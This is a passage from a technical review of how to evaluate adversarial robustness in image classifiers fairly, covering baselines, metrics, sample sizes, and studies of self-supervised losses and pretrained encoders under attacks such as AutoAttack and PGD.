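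Self-supervised methods usually rely on strong crops and colour changes, so their baselines should use the same augmentation. The control for a rotation head should train on the same rotated images without the rotation loss. Extra heads add parameters, and sometimes computation at test time, so their control should be a single-head network of the same total size.

Each model also needs training settings that suit it. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with SGD, the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, and got 75.06% clean accuracy, but with Lion, a newer optimiser, it reached 94.35%. A convolutional network scored about 92.5% with either optimiser. Copying one model's settings to another can therefore make a baseline score much lower than it could. It is fairer to give every model the same number of tuning runs and choose its settings using images outside the test set.

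Clean accuracy is harder to equalise because it is an outcome of training. Many methods, such as TRADES, have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The developer can train models with each method at several settings and compare the models whose clean accuracy is closest.

Finally, a fair comparison tests every model with an equally strong attack. PGD accuracy is a poor substitute for AutoAttack accuracy because the gap between them varies. Bartoldson and colleagues put the gap at about 1 point for their kind of network. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a fast adversarial training method reached 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

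Running the same attack on every model isn't always enough either. The RobustBench leaderboard includes three networks that were each made by adding a component to an adversarially trained network. One adds a neural ODE, a block of layers that solves a differential equation. The other two add MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small deviations of features from their average.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
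|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

All three additions seem to help under AutoAttack. The last column shows results from attacks that take the addition into account: a transfer attack from the original network for the ODE block, and BPDA for MeanSparse. Under these attacks, all three modified networks are less robust than the originals.

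### Four models and two references

The smallest useful experiment trains four models. Two use the plain architecture and two the modified one, and in each pair only one model gets the ingredient under test, such as self-supervised pretraining. With invented robust accuracies, the result might look like this:

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backbone | 0% | 2% |
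| Modified backbone | 30% | 44% |

A paper that compared only the first model with the last could report that its method adds 44 points. The full table shows that the modified backbone adds 30 points without pretraining, and that pretraining adds 2 points on the plain backbone and 14 on the modified one. The 12-point difference between those two effects is the interaction, the part of pretraining's benefit that depends on the modified backbone. But if the modified backbone masks gradients, both figures in the bottom row are too high and the interaction may not exist. Habibi and colleagues trained all four models, although their plain network reached only 82.17% clean accuracy.

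A well-tuned standard network is another useful baseline. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, at 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. If a network like this keeps 20% accuracy under the developer's attack at 8/255, the attack is probably too weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a milder attack because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to compare. Two training setups looked more robust under the milder attack but no better under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

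The standard network also shows how much clean accuracy a method loses, provided the standard network's own accuracy is correct. In Bunzel's initial figures, one adversarially trained ResNet-18 beat its standard counterpart by 21 points on clean CIFAR-10 images. The standard network's accuracy was wrong, and correcting it to 93.02% removed the anomaly. The measured loss also depends on which standard network is used. The average loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 7.6 points against a standard model with a similar architecture, but 12.0 points against the best standard model.

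The other reference is an adversarially trained network, ideally with the same architecture and data as the new model. The developer should attack both models with the same suite instead of just copying the reference's score from a leaderboard. This matters most for randomised models. *RobustBench* accepts only deterministic models with usable gradients and no optimisation loop at test time, so a randomised model's score comes from a different protocol.

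### Which number to compare

A different model can score best on each of three common measures. In this invented example, each model is tested against a weak attack and a strong one with the same budget.

| Model | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Drop from clean to strong | Average of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | **40%** | 56% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 38% | **46%** | 44% |
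| C | 94% | 84% | 20% | 79% | **52%** |

Model A has the highest accuracy under the strong attack. Model B loses the smallest share of its clean accuracy, and model C has the best average.

A classifies more images correctly than B in every condition, even though B has the smaller percentage drop. A model can have a small drop because it had few correct answers to lose. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so its drop is 0%. The percentage drop measures only the share of a model's correct answers that an attacker can overturn, and it needs to be reported with the two accuracies behind it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares models mainly by this drop, averaged over attacks. By that measure, one self-supervised model beats a supervised one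 that has higher accuracy under attack.

C has the best average because it does well against the weak attack, but an attacker who could use either attack would not choose that one. The average also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes, so adding two more weak attacks would widen C's lead without making C any safer.

Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, and the ranking can then depend on the formula. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), the adversarial training method AWP has 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and another method, SOVR, has 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has the higher arithmetic mean, 65.65 against 65.60. AWP has the higher harmonic mean, 61.93 against 61.63, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower accuracy. The standard network, with 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, still has an arithmetic mean of 47.4, but its harmonic mean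 is zero. Bunzel deliberately keeps the two accuracies separate. The safest basis for comparing methods is absolute robust accuracy under the strongest attack, reported next to clean accuracy.

### How many test images

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of images has a sampling error. If the accuracy is $p$ and the evaluator attacks $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

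The standard error for 11% robust accuracy on 100 images is $\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89 / 100}$, or about 3.1 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is two standard errors either side, from 5% to 17%. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is 0.3 points and the interval is 10.4% to 11.6%. So 100 images are enough to distinguish a robust model from a broken one, but not to show that a model with 15% robust accuracy is better than one with 11%.

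*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network Swin-L scored 62.3% on this sample and 59.56% on RobustBench, which uses 5,000 images. The standard error on 1,000 images is 1.5 points, so a gap of this size is not surprising. ConvNeXt-L also scored higher on the smaller sample, 60.1% against 58.48%, so that sample was probably a little easy for both networks. Swin-L ranked above ConvNeXt-L on both samples.

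Every model in a comparison should be tested on the same images. Suppose one model is robust on 450 of 1,000 images and another on 480. If the two were tested on separate samples, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same images, the evaluator can count the images on which they disagree. If only the first model is robust on 40 images and only the second on 70, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point, and the difference is probably real. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and omits the FAB attack, which gives scores about half a point above RobustBench's. This doesn't bias comparisons within the paper, because the baselines are tested the same way, but comparing its scores with RobustBench's would be misleading.

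More images don't reduce the variation between training runs. The fast method that scored 42.43% under AutoAttack varied by ±0.58 points over three runs, and a rival averaged 41.65% with ±0.45. A single run of each could have ranked them in either order. Training each of the four models three times takes twelve runs, which is feasible on CIFAR-10.

### Why fog and noise are a different test

Researchers often test models on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. These corruptions do not depend on the model, whereas an attacker looks for the change that most hurts the model being tested. A model can therefore do well on average over corruptions and still fail every time under attack. The standard WideResNet, for example, has 73.46% accuracy on corrupted images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Random noise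 is especially weak because the effects of most of its small changes cancel, as in the earlier linear example.

Robustness to attack does not guarantee robustness to corruption either. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images with the most severe fog. The standard network scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Heavy fog changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so training within that budget may not help. However, Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when averaged over all corruptions. On ImageNet, one adversarially trained WideResNet in their tables scores 36.09% on corrupted images, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50, although it leads by 38.14% to 0.00% under AutoAttack. Corruption accuracy is therefore worth reporting in a separate column.

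### What adversarial training reaches now

Habibi and colleagues cite two CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first, 73.71%, comes from a model by Bartoldson and colleagues that still leads RobustBench and took $1.43 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train. The second, 75.28%, comes from the MeanSparse network, whose best known robust accuracy is now 73.10%. But Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and Wu and colleagues have since reported 74.97% robust accuracy with 95.76% clean accuracy.

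They trained that network for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. At the speed they report, with 50,000 images per epoch, this would take about 43 hours. Their smaller network, which scored 71.31%, would have needed under three. Scale alone seems unlikely to produce much higher scores. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited data.

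Few new methods will use that much compute, so smaller baselines are more useful. RobustBench lists these best known figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every network except the first was adversarially trained.

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| PreActResNet-18, Wong and colleagues' one-step method | none | 83.34 | 43.21 |
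| ResNet-50 | none | 87.03 | 49.25 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The ResNet-18 beats the larger ResNet-50 because its developers used a better training method. Comparing a new method with an old adversarially trained baseline can therefore make the new method look better than it is, even when both use the same architecture.

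The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255. The highest robust accuracy in Croce and colleagues' table is 59.68%, from a Swin-L with 78.62% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy is the closest baseline in Croce and colleagues' table for a ResNet-50 with an added self-supervised loss.

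## Adding a self-supervised loss to ordinary training

The simplest way to use self-supervision is to add a self-supervised loss to ordinary training on labels. The network learns both tasks at once, so it needs no separate pretraining stage. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in 2019 with rotation prediction, but their best-known result comes from networks that also had adversarial training.

### One backbone, a label head and a rotation head

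Both heads read the output of the backbone's last layer. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and make the four rotated copies of each.
2. Run the backbone on all the copies.
3. Apply the label head to the upright copies and compute the cross-entropy with the true labels.
4. Apply the rotation head to all four copies and compute the rotation loss $L_{\text{rot}}$ given earlier.
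5. Add the two losses and update the backbone and both heads together.

The combined loss is

$$L(x, y) = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda L_{\text{rot}}(x), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The rotation loss does not directly affect the label head's weights, so it can influence the predicted label only by changing the features that the backbone computes. After training, the developer can discard the rotation head, and the classifier then needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

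Joint training with four copies of every image takes about four times the computation of ordinary training, while one-step adversarial training takes about twice the computation. Adding just one randomly rotated copy of each image halves the computation for joint training, but that only matches the one-step method. Joint training therefore saves computation only when compared with multi-step adversarial training.

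### The 2019 result and its missing model

In their main robustness experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues attacked each training image with ten steps of PGD, then computed both losses on the attacked image. They used a WideResNet-40-2 and a budget of 8/255. Using 100 attack steps instead of 20 at test time did not change the results.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
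| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with rotation loss | 95.5 | no figure |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotation loss | 83.5 | 50.4 |

The clean accuracy in the second row comes from a separate experiment, in which the ordinary network scored 94.7%. A fair comparison needs all four of these models, but neither the paper nor its appendices report an attack on the second.

The 5.6-point gain from adding rotations to adversarial training seems to be real. SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, did no better than PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Adding rotations to TRADES, a stronger starting method, raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. In the main version, the training attack was designed to raise both the label loss and the rotation loss. Robustness was similar in an appendix experiment where the attack targeted only the label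 loss, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rotation loss itself is the main source of the gain. In their formula, though, the rotation head receives attacked images in both versions.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the rotation loss without adversarial examples in other experiments, including one that tested accuracy on corrupted images rather than attacked ones. Mean accuracy over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and fell only for JPEG compression, by a small amount. As a control, they trained an ordinary network on rotated images without the rotation loss, and its accuracy on corrupted images fell to 63.7%, so the rotated images alone probably did not produce the improvement. However, the control was at a disadvantage because it had to learn to label sideways and upside-down images, which the joint network's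 label head never saw in training.

Even this improvement depends on the set-up. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, added several self-supervised losses to ordinary training and averaged ten runs of each. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 66.22% for the plain network, 64.40% with rotation prediction, and 71.02% with a jigsaw loss, which trains the network to identify how the tiles of an image have been shuffled. On corrupted MNIST digits, each of the four losses they tried lowered accuracy by more than five points. Their rotation task used eight angles instead of four, and their plain CIFAR-10 network reached only 86.85% on clean images, so this isn't a direct replication. They did not test adversarial attacks.

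*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) also reports that adding a rotation head does not reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 labels. This is an indirect reason to doubt that the extra loss makes the label head give up fragile but useful features. If it did, clean accuracy should probably have fallen, as it does in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Attacked and unattacked rotations

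*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) examines how the self-supervised loss interacts with adversarial training. It compares several ways of adding the rotation task when training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

In the simplest, which they describe as just adding the self-supervised loss, the label head still trains on PGD examples. Only the rotated copies are unattacked. The name could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the network had no adversarial training. In fact, every model for which the study reports robust accuracy had adversarial examples in its training, including the baseline. The same is true of the follow-up, *When does visual self-supervision aid adversarial training in improving adversarial robustness?* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2022), which gives averages over ten runs:

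| Training, all with adversarial examples | Clean (%) | 3/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation loss | 85.16 | 72.73 | 46.00 | 35.83 |
| Rotation loss on unattacked copies | 86.49 | 73.16 | 43.59 | 33.03 |
| Rotation loss on attacked copies, attack uses both losses | 84.54 | 72.70 | 46.88 | 36.80 |

The rotation loss on unattacked copies improves accuracy on clean images and against very small perturbations. The advantage is gone by 4/255, and at the training budget of 8/255 the network is 2.4 points less robust than the baseline. When the copies are attacked, the network instead gains a little robustness and loses some clean accuracy. Kucer and colleagues interpret training on attacked copies as a form of ensemble adversarial training, since the network learns to resist attacks on two tasks.

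The gain is also much smaller than in the first study. In 2021 the method with attacked rotations scored 48.11% at 8/255, against 44.69% for the baseline, a difference of 3.4 points. Over ten runs the difference is 0.9 points, which is about three standard errors and so probably not due to chance.

The first study also replaced rotations with jigsaw puzzles and got 47.57%, close to the 48.11% for rotations. Kucer and colleagues concluded that rotation prediction has no particular advantage. Repeated runs of one method typically differ by more than half a point, so these figures can't show which task is better. They also don't show how a jigsaw loss would perform without adversarial examples.

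Later work has continued to combine auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. For example, *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses auxiliary tasks to improve adversarial training when training data are limited, not to replace it.

### What happens without adversarial examples

In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) trained networks with a joint loss so that they could use the self-supervised part to repair images at test time. They also report how the networks performed without repair, which directly tests joint training alone.

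Besides rotation prediction, they tried a label-consistency loss, which penalises the squared difference between the label scores for two randomly altered versions of an image. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the label-consistency test, added one with a reconstruction loss, and ran AutoAttack on both. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no adversarial examples in training and no repair at test time.

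| Network and added loss | Source | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | both | 90.54 | 15.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, rotation | Shi and colleagues | 73.64 | 5.77 | 0.47 | – |
| ResNet-18, label consistency | Ma and colleagues | 86.42 | 22.04 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-18, reconstruction | Ma and colleagues | 83.24 | 12.88 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
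| WideResNet-28-10, none | both | 95.13 | 14.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| WideResNet-28-10, rotation | Shi and colleagues | 88.68 | 30.21 | 8.52 | – |
| WideResNet-28-10, label consistency | Shi and colleagues | 93.40 | 59.23 | 3.55 | – |

With any of the three added losses, ResNet-18 correctly classifies less than 2% of images under PGD. All three also reduce clean accuracy, and the rotation loss lowers it by nearly 17 points. A drop in clean accuracy therefore does not show that a network has become robust.

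The larger network with the rotation loss keeps 8.52%. Shi and colleagues take such figures as evidence that joint training improves robustness. But they also added Gaussian noise to the training images (standard deviation 0.1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1) and did not report a network trained with that noise but without the rotation loss, so the noise may account for some or all of the difference. They also used only 20 PGD steps on this network, and a stronger attack could lower the figure.

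The Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method that limits the ℓ2 norm, reduces their model's accuracy to 0.08%, but with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The longest perturbation possible at 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74, so this attack allows larger perturbations and doesn't settle whether the 8.52% is entirely sound. Even if it is, it is far below the 43.21% that RobustBench lists for one-step adversarial training of a smaller network.

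On the same network, label consistency gives 59.23% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.55% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would make it look like a good defence.

On MNIST, Shi and colleagues found a larger effect. A convolutional network trained with a reconstruction loss kept 27.54% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary one. A fully connected network with the same loss kept only 0.58%. Both networks with the reconstruction loss were also trained on heavy noise, and there was again no noise-only control, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed.

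The AutoAttack results from Ma and colleagues are the clearest evidence on joint training without adversarial examples. They cover two losses on one architecture, and neither loss gives the network useful robustness. The only evidence on rotation prediction comes from PGD. A conclusive test would need only two networks trained with the same augmentation, one with the rotation loss and one without, and both evaluated with AutoAttack.

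### Why the label score can stay fragile

Let $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is right when $m(x)$ is positive. Suppose $m$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. Then no attack within the budget can change a correct answer if

$$m(x) > K\varepsilon.$$

To guarantee robustness in this way, training must make the lead large relative to $K$. Neither term in the joint loss measures $K$, because neither includes a search over nearby images like the inner maximum of adversarial training.

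A small example shows how both heads can do well on clean images while the label head remains easy to fool. Suppose the object's shape contributes 0.3 to the label score and a faint pattern across the 3,072 pixel values contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.8. If the pattern has weights of size 0.01, as in the earlier linear example, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can lower its contribution by 0.96. The label score falls to −0.16 and the prediction is wrong. A rotation head that uses only the shape still predicts the right angle. Its loss is already low, so increasing λ does little to remove the pattern from the backbone's features. Keeping the pattern also lowers the label loss, because it helps classify clean images.

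The two heads can separate their features in this way because a linear rotation head uses very little of what the backbone computes. Its four probabilities depend only on the differences between four scores, so they depend on at most three directions in feature space. A ResNet-18 backbone has 512 features, which leaves at least 509 directions in which the features can change without affecting the predicted rotation, and the label head can use any of them.

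This argument shows that a rotation loss need not help, but it still could. Rotation prediction changes which features the backbone learns, and a network with limited capacity might drop some fragile features to make room for shape. If that effect were strong, giving the rotation loss more weight should make the network more robust. Kucer and colleagues varied the weight λ on unattacked rotations in their adversarially trained networks and found no such trend. At 8/255, accuracy was 44.69% with λ = 0, 44.51% with λ = 0.5, 41.59% with λ = 1 and 38.70% with λ = 2. A larger λ also reduces the relative weight of the adversarial label loss, so the decline doesn't prove that rotation prediction itself reduces robustness.

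The label-consistency loss avoids one of these problems because it acts directly on the label scores, but it still compares only randomly altered versions of an image. An attacker searches for the small change that moves the scores most, and random crops, flips and noise will almost never produce that change.

The self-supervised task does not necessarily rely on robust features either. Shi and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at the label also raised the self-supervised loss. The attacks evidently moved the shared features enough to disrupt both tasks, even though the network had trained on both.

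## Self-supervised pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning

In joint training, the label loss shapes the backbone from the first step. A developer can instead train the backbone on the self-supervised task alone and introduce the labels afterwards. If the self-supervised task doesn't reward learning fragile features, the finished classifier may have few of them to use. Published tests appear to contradict each other. One study finds self-supervised networks easier to attack than supervised ones, and another finds them generally harder.

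### How the two stages work

During pretraining, a small network called the projection head usually sits between the backbone's features and the self-supervised loss. After pretraining, the developer discards the head and trains a classifier on labelled images, either by fitting a linear probe on the frozen backbone or by fine-tuning the whole network. Researchers often call a pretrained backbone an encoder, and many developers download one instead of training their own.

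The first choice is the pretraining objective, which has to stop the network from giving every image the same features. Identical features would make two views of an image match perfectly, but a classifier could learn nothing from them. SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive methods, while BYOL and DINO use self-distillation. SwAV sorts features into clusters of equal size and predicts one view's cluster from the other view. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlations between entries of the feature vector. Masked autoencoders (MAE) reconstruct hidden pixels, which they could not do if every image had the same features.

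The developer also chooses the type of backbone. Most published comparisons use either the convolutional network ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. ViT-B/16, for example, is a mid-sized ViT with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Pretraining from scratch is computationally intensive. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR for 500 epochs. Each epoch processes two views of every image, so by Bartoldson and colleagues' count, this takes about as much computation as 110 epochs of ten-step adversarial training. The two-stage method therefore saves a lot of computation only if someone else has already trained the encoder.

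### Why contrastive features may be easier to attack

The study that finds a disadvantage is by Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. Their explanation starts from the contrastive loss for an image $x$:

$$L(x) = -\log \frac{s(x, x^+)}{s(x, x^+) + \sum_i s(x, x_i^-)}, \qquad s(a,b) = e^{f(a) \cdot f(b)/\tau}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector, scaled to length 1, so every image is a point on a sphere. The other view of the same image is $x^+$, and the $x_i^-$ are the other images in the batch. The constant τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. The loss falls when the features of the two views move closer together and when those of the other images move farther away.

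Without labels, the loss also pushes one cat photograph away from another. Gupta and colleagues call such pairs false negatives. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 of the other 511 belong to the same class as any given image. The argument is that false negatives spread the images evenly over the sphere instead of grouping them by class, which makes the classes wide and leaves little space between them. Many images would then lie close to a class boundary, and a small perturbation could push them across it.

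Supervised contrastive learning makes a good control, because it uses a similar loss but has labels, so images of the same class attract each other. In the supervised network, images from different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images from the same class. In the self-supervised network the ratio was only 1.19. Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs each, with nearly the same augmentation, and averaged five runs:

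| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 18.6 | – |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR, likely false negatives removed | 93.5 | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The last row shows the paper's remedy, which is to ignore any negative pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold during pretraining, since two very similar images probably belong to the same class. Similarity is a less reliable sign of this early in training, when the features are poor, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and falls gradually to 0.7. The method needs no adversarial examples and adds almost no computation. It closes about half of the gap to supervised contrastive learning and brings SimCLR level with ordinary supervised training.

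The remedy's success supports the first step of the argument. If false negatives are the cause, though, they should matter less when there are more classes. The CIFAR results fit this prediction. At 1/255, the self-supervised network keeps 13% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the supervised contrastive one keeps 16%, a smaller gap than the 15% and 25% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results do not fit, because the published SimCLR encoder is far less robust than the supervised one even though, with 1,000 classes, a batch of 4,096 images contains only about four false negatives for each image. Different training recipes may explain part of the ImageNet gap.

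The third step is the weakest. As in the earlier condition $m(x) > K\varepsilon$, robustness depends on both the classifier's lead and how fast a perturbation can change it. Wider gaps between classes increase the lead, but they don't help if a tiny change in the pixels moves the features a long way. Çağatan and colleagues measured distances between and within classes for their encoders on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. However, they tested only eight encoders and used a weak attack, so their result doesn't rule out a link.

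### An advantage averaged over 34 attacks

Çağatan and colleagues compared seven published self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one, all pretrained on ImageNet. They ran 34 attacks on each. Eighteen of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for every image, and the other 16 use universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to all images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, and "drop" is the average share of clean accuracy lost.

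| Encoder | Clean | All 34 attacks | Drop | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | 40-step PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 46% | 34.0 | 47.8 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 48% | 32.9 | 45.8 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 48% | 33.1 | 41.3 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 49% | 33.1 | 40.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 55% | 31.4 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 55% | 27.3 | 41.9 | 0.1 |
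| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 57% | 27.9 | 37.8 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 53% | 26.6 | 38.3 | 0.2 |

The paper reports that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than the supervised one, but its own averages support this for only four of the seven self-supervised models. DINO is about level with the supervised encoder, and SwAV is worse. SimCLR loses a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the supervised encoder, 53% against 55%, but its accuracy under attack is 2.4 points lower because its clean accuracy is 7.2 points lower. Its smaller average drop comes only from the universal attacks. Under per-image attacks, SimCLR loses 61% of its clean accuracy and the supervised encoder loses 59%.

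The attack budgets matter more than the ranking. The supplement lists ε = 0.25 and ε = 1 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD without giving a unit, which is almost certainly 1/255, because the FGSM results closely match those of Gupta and colleagues for the same encoders at 0.25/255 and 1/255. For instance, BYOL scores 39.41% and 13.47% in one paper and 39.40% and 13.50% in the other. The smaller budget is a quarter of one step in 8-bit colour, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would largely erase the perturbation.

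At the larger perturbation budget, which is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, 40 steps of PGD reduce the accuracy of all eight encoders to between 0.1% and 1.2%. Their average accuracy across attacks stays above 30% because many of the other attacks hardly work. For example, a one-pixel attack leaves the supervised encoder at 73.3%.

The PGD attack at the smaller budget also seems badly tuned. SimCLR's accuracy is 26.8% after 40 steps of PGD but 24.3% after one step of FGSM. Athalye and colleagues list an iterative attack doing worse than a one-step attack as a warning sign. Gupta and colleagues ran 40-step PGD at the same budget on what appears to be the same encoder, and accuracy fell to 10.9%.

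### Where the two studies agree

The two papers mostly agree on per-image attacks. Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, Gupta and colleagues measured accuracies of 4.4% for SimCLR, 10.8% for SwAV, 16.2% for the supervised ResNet-50 and 17.3% for BYOL. In Çağatan and colleagues' per-image averages, SimCLR and SwAV also score below the supervised encoder, and BYOL scores slightly above it. Çağatan and colleagues reach a different overall conclusion because they include more self-supervised methods, count universal perturbations and measure percentage drops.

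The real dispute is about MoCoV3. It uses a contrastive loss, so by the false-negative argument it should be fragile, but it has the best average of the eight ResNet-50 encoders. Gupta and colleagues tested only its transformer version, which scored 27.9% under the same attack, against 47.0% for a supervised transformer. In Çağatan and colleagues' tests, MoCoV3 also did worse as a transformer, with a 51% drop for ViT-B and 46% for ResNet-50. DINO did better as a transformer, with a 42% drop for ViT-B and 55% for ResNet-50, so neither the objective nor the architecture alone predicts the result.

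They also compared three versions of MoCo, where the drop was 71% for the first, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. They attribute the smaller drops mainly to the projection head added in the second version and the prediction head added in the third. But each version changed several things at once, including augmentation and batch size, and clean accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.6%, so comparing these published encoders can't show which change mattered.

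Whether DINO appears more robust than supervised training can also depend on which supervised network it is compared with. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) attacked a DINO ViT-B/16 with PGD at ε = 0.001, or about 0.26/255. It kept 56.8% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for a supervised ViT-B/16. Gupta and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy for DINO at 0.25/255, 57.9%, but their supervised ViT-B/16 kept 59.6%. The two teams used different supervised networks, and the accuracies of those networks differed by 12 points, which is more than the gap between DINO and the supervised baseline in either study.

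### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

Çağatan and colleagues also transferred their ImageNet encoders to nine other image-classification datasets. With frozen backbones and linear classifiers, all seven self-supervised encoders had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised one. MoCoV3 led the supervised encoder by 9.1 points (40.3% against 31.2%). After fine-tuning, its lead was 4.1 points (51.7% against 47.6%), and SwAV and SimCLR fell behind the supervised encoder.

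This is plausible because fine-tuning trains every backbone on the same labels, which makes them more alike. But the fine-tuned averages are hard to check, because the supplement prints the same per-image fine-tuning results for three different datasets, and these are identical to the linear-probe results for one of those datasets.

The same researchers tested whether the backbone or the head was at fault by comparing how far FGSM rotated the logit vector with how far it rotated the feature vector. With linear probes, encoders whose logits rotated more relative to their features tended to lose more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79%, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. A regression on this ratio and a similar one for size explained 56% to 85% of the variation between encoders, but two predictors fitted to eight data points would explain nearly 30% by chance.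 After fine-tuning, the regression explained between 5% and 52%, and SwAV lost only 17%.

In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and the usual score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. On the Pascal VOC dataset with frozen backbones, attacks reduced the supervised model's score from 74.2 to 16.5. The self-supervised models scored between 75.6 and 77.9 before the attacks and between 18.8 and 20.5 under attack. On street scenes from Cityscapes, the supervised model scored 16.1 under attack, higher than five of the seven self-supervised models.

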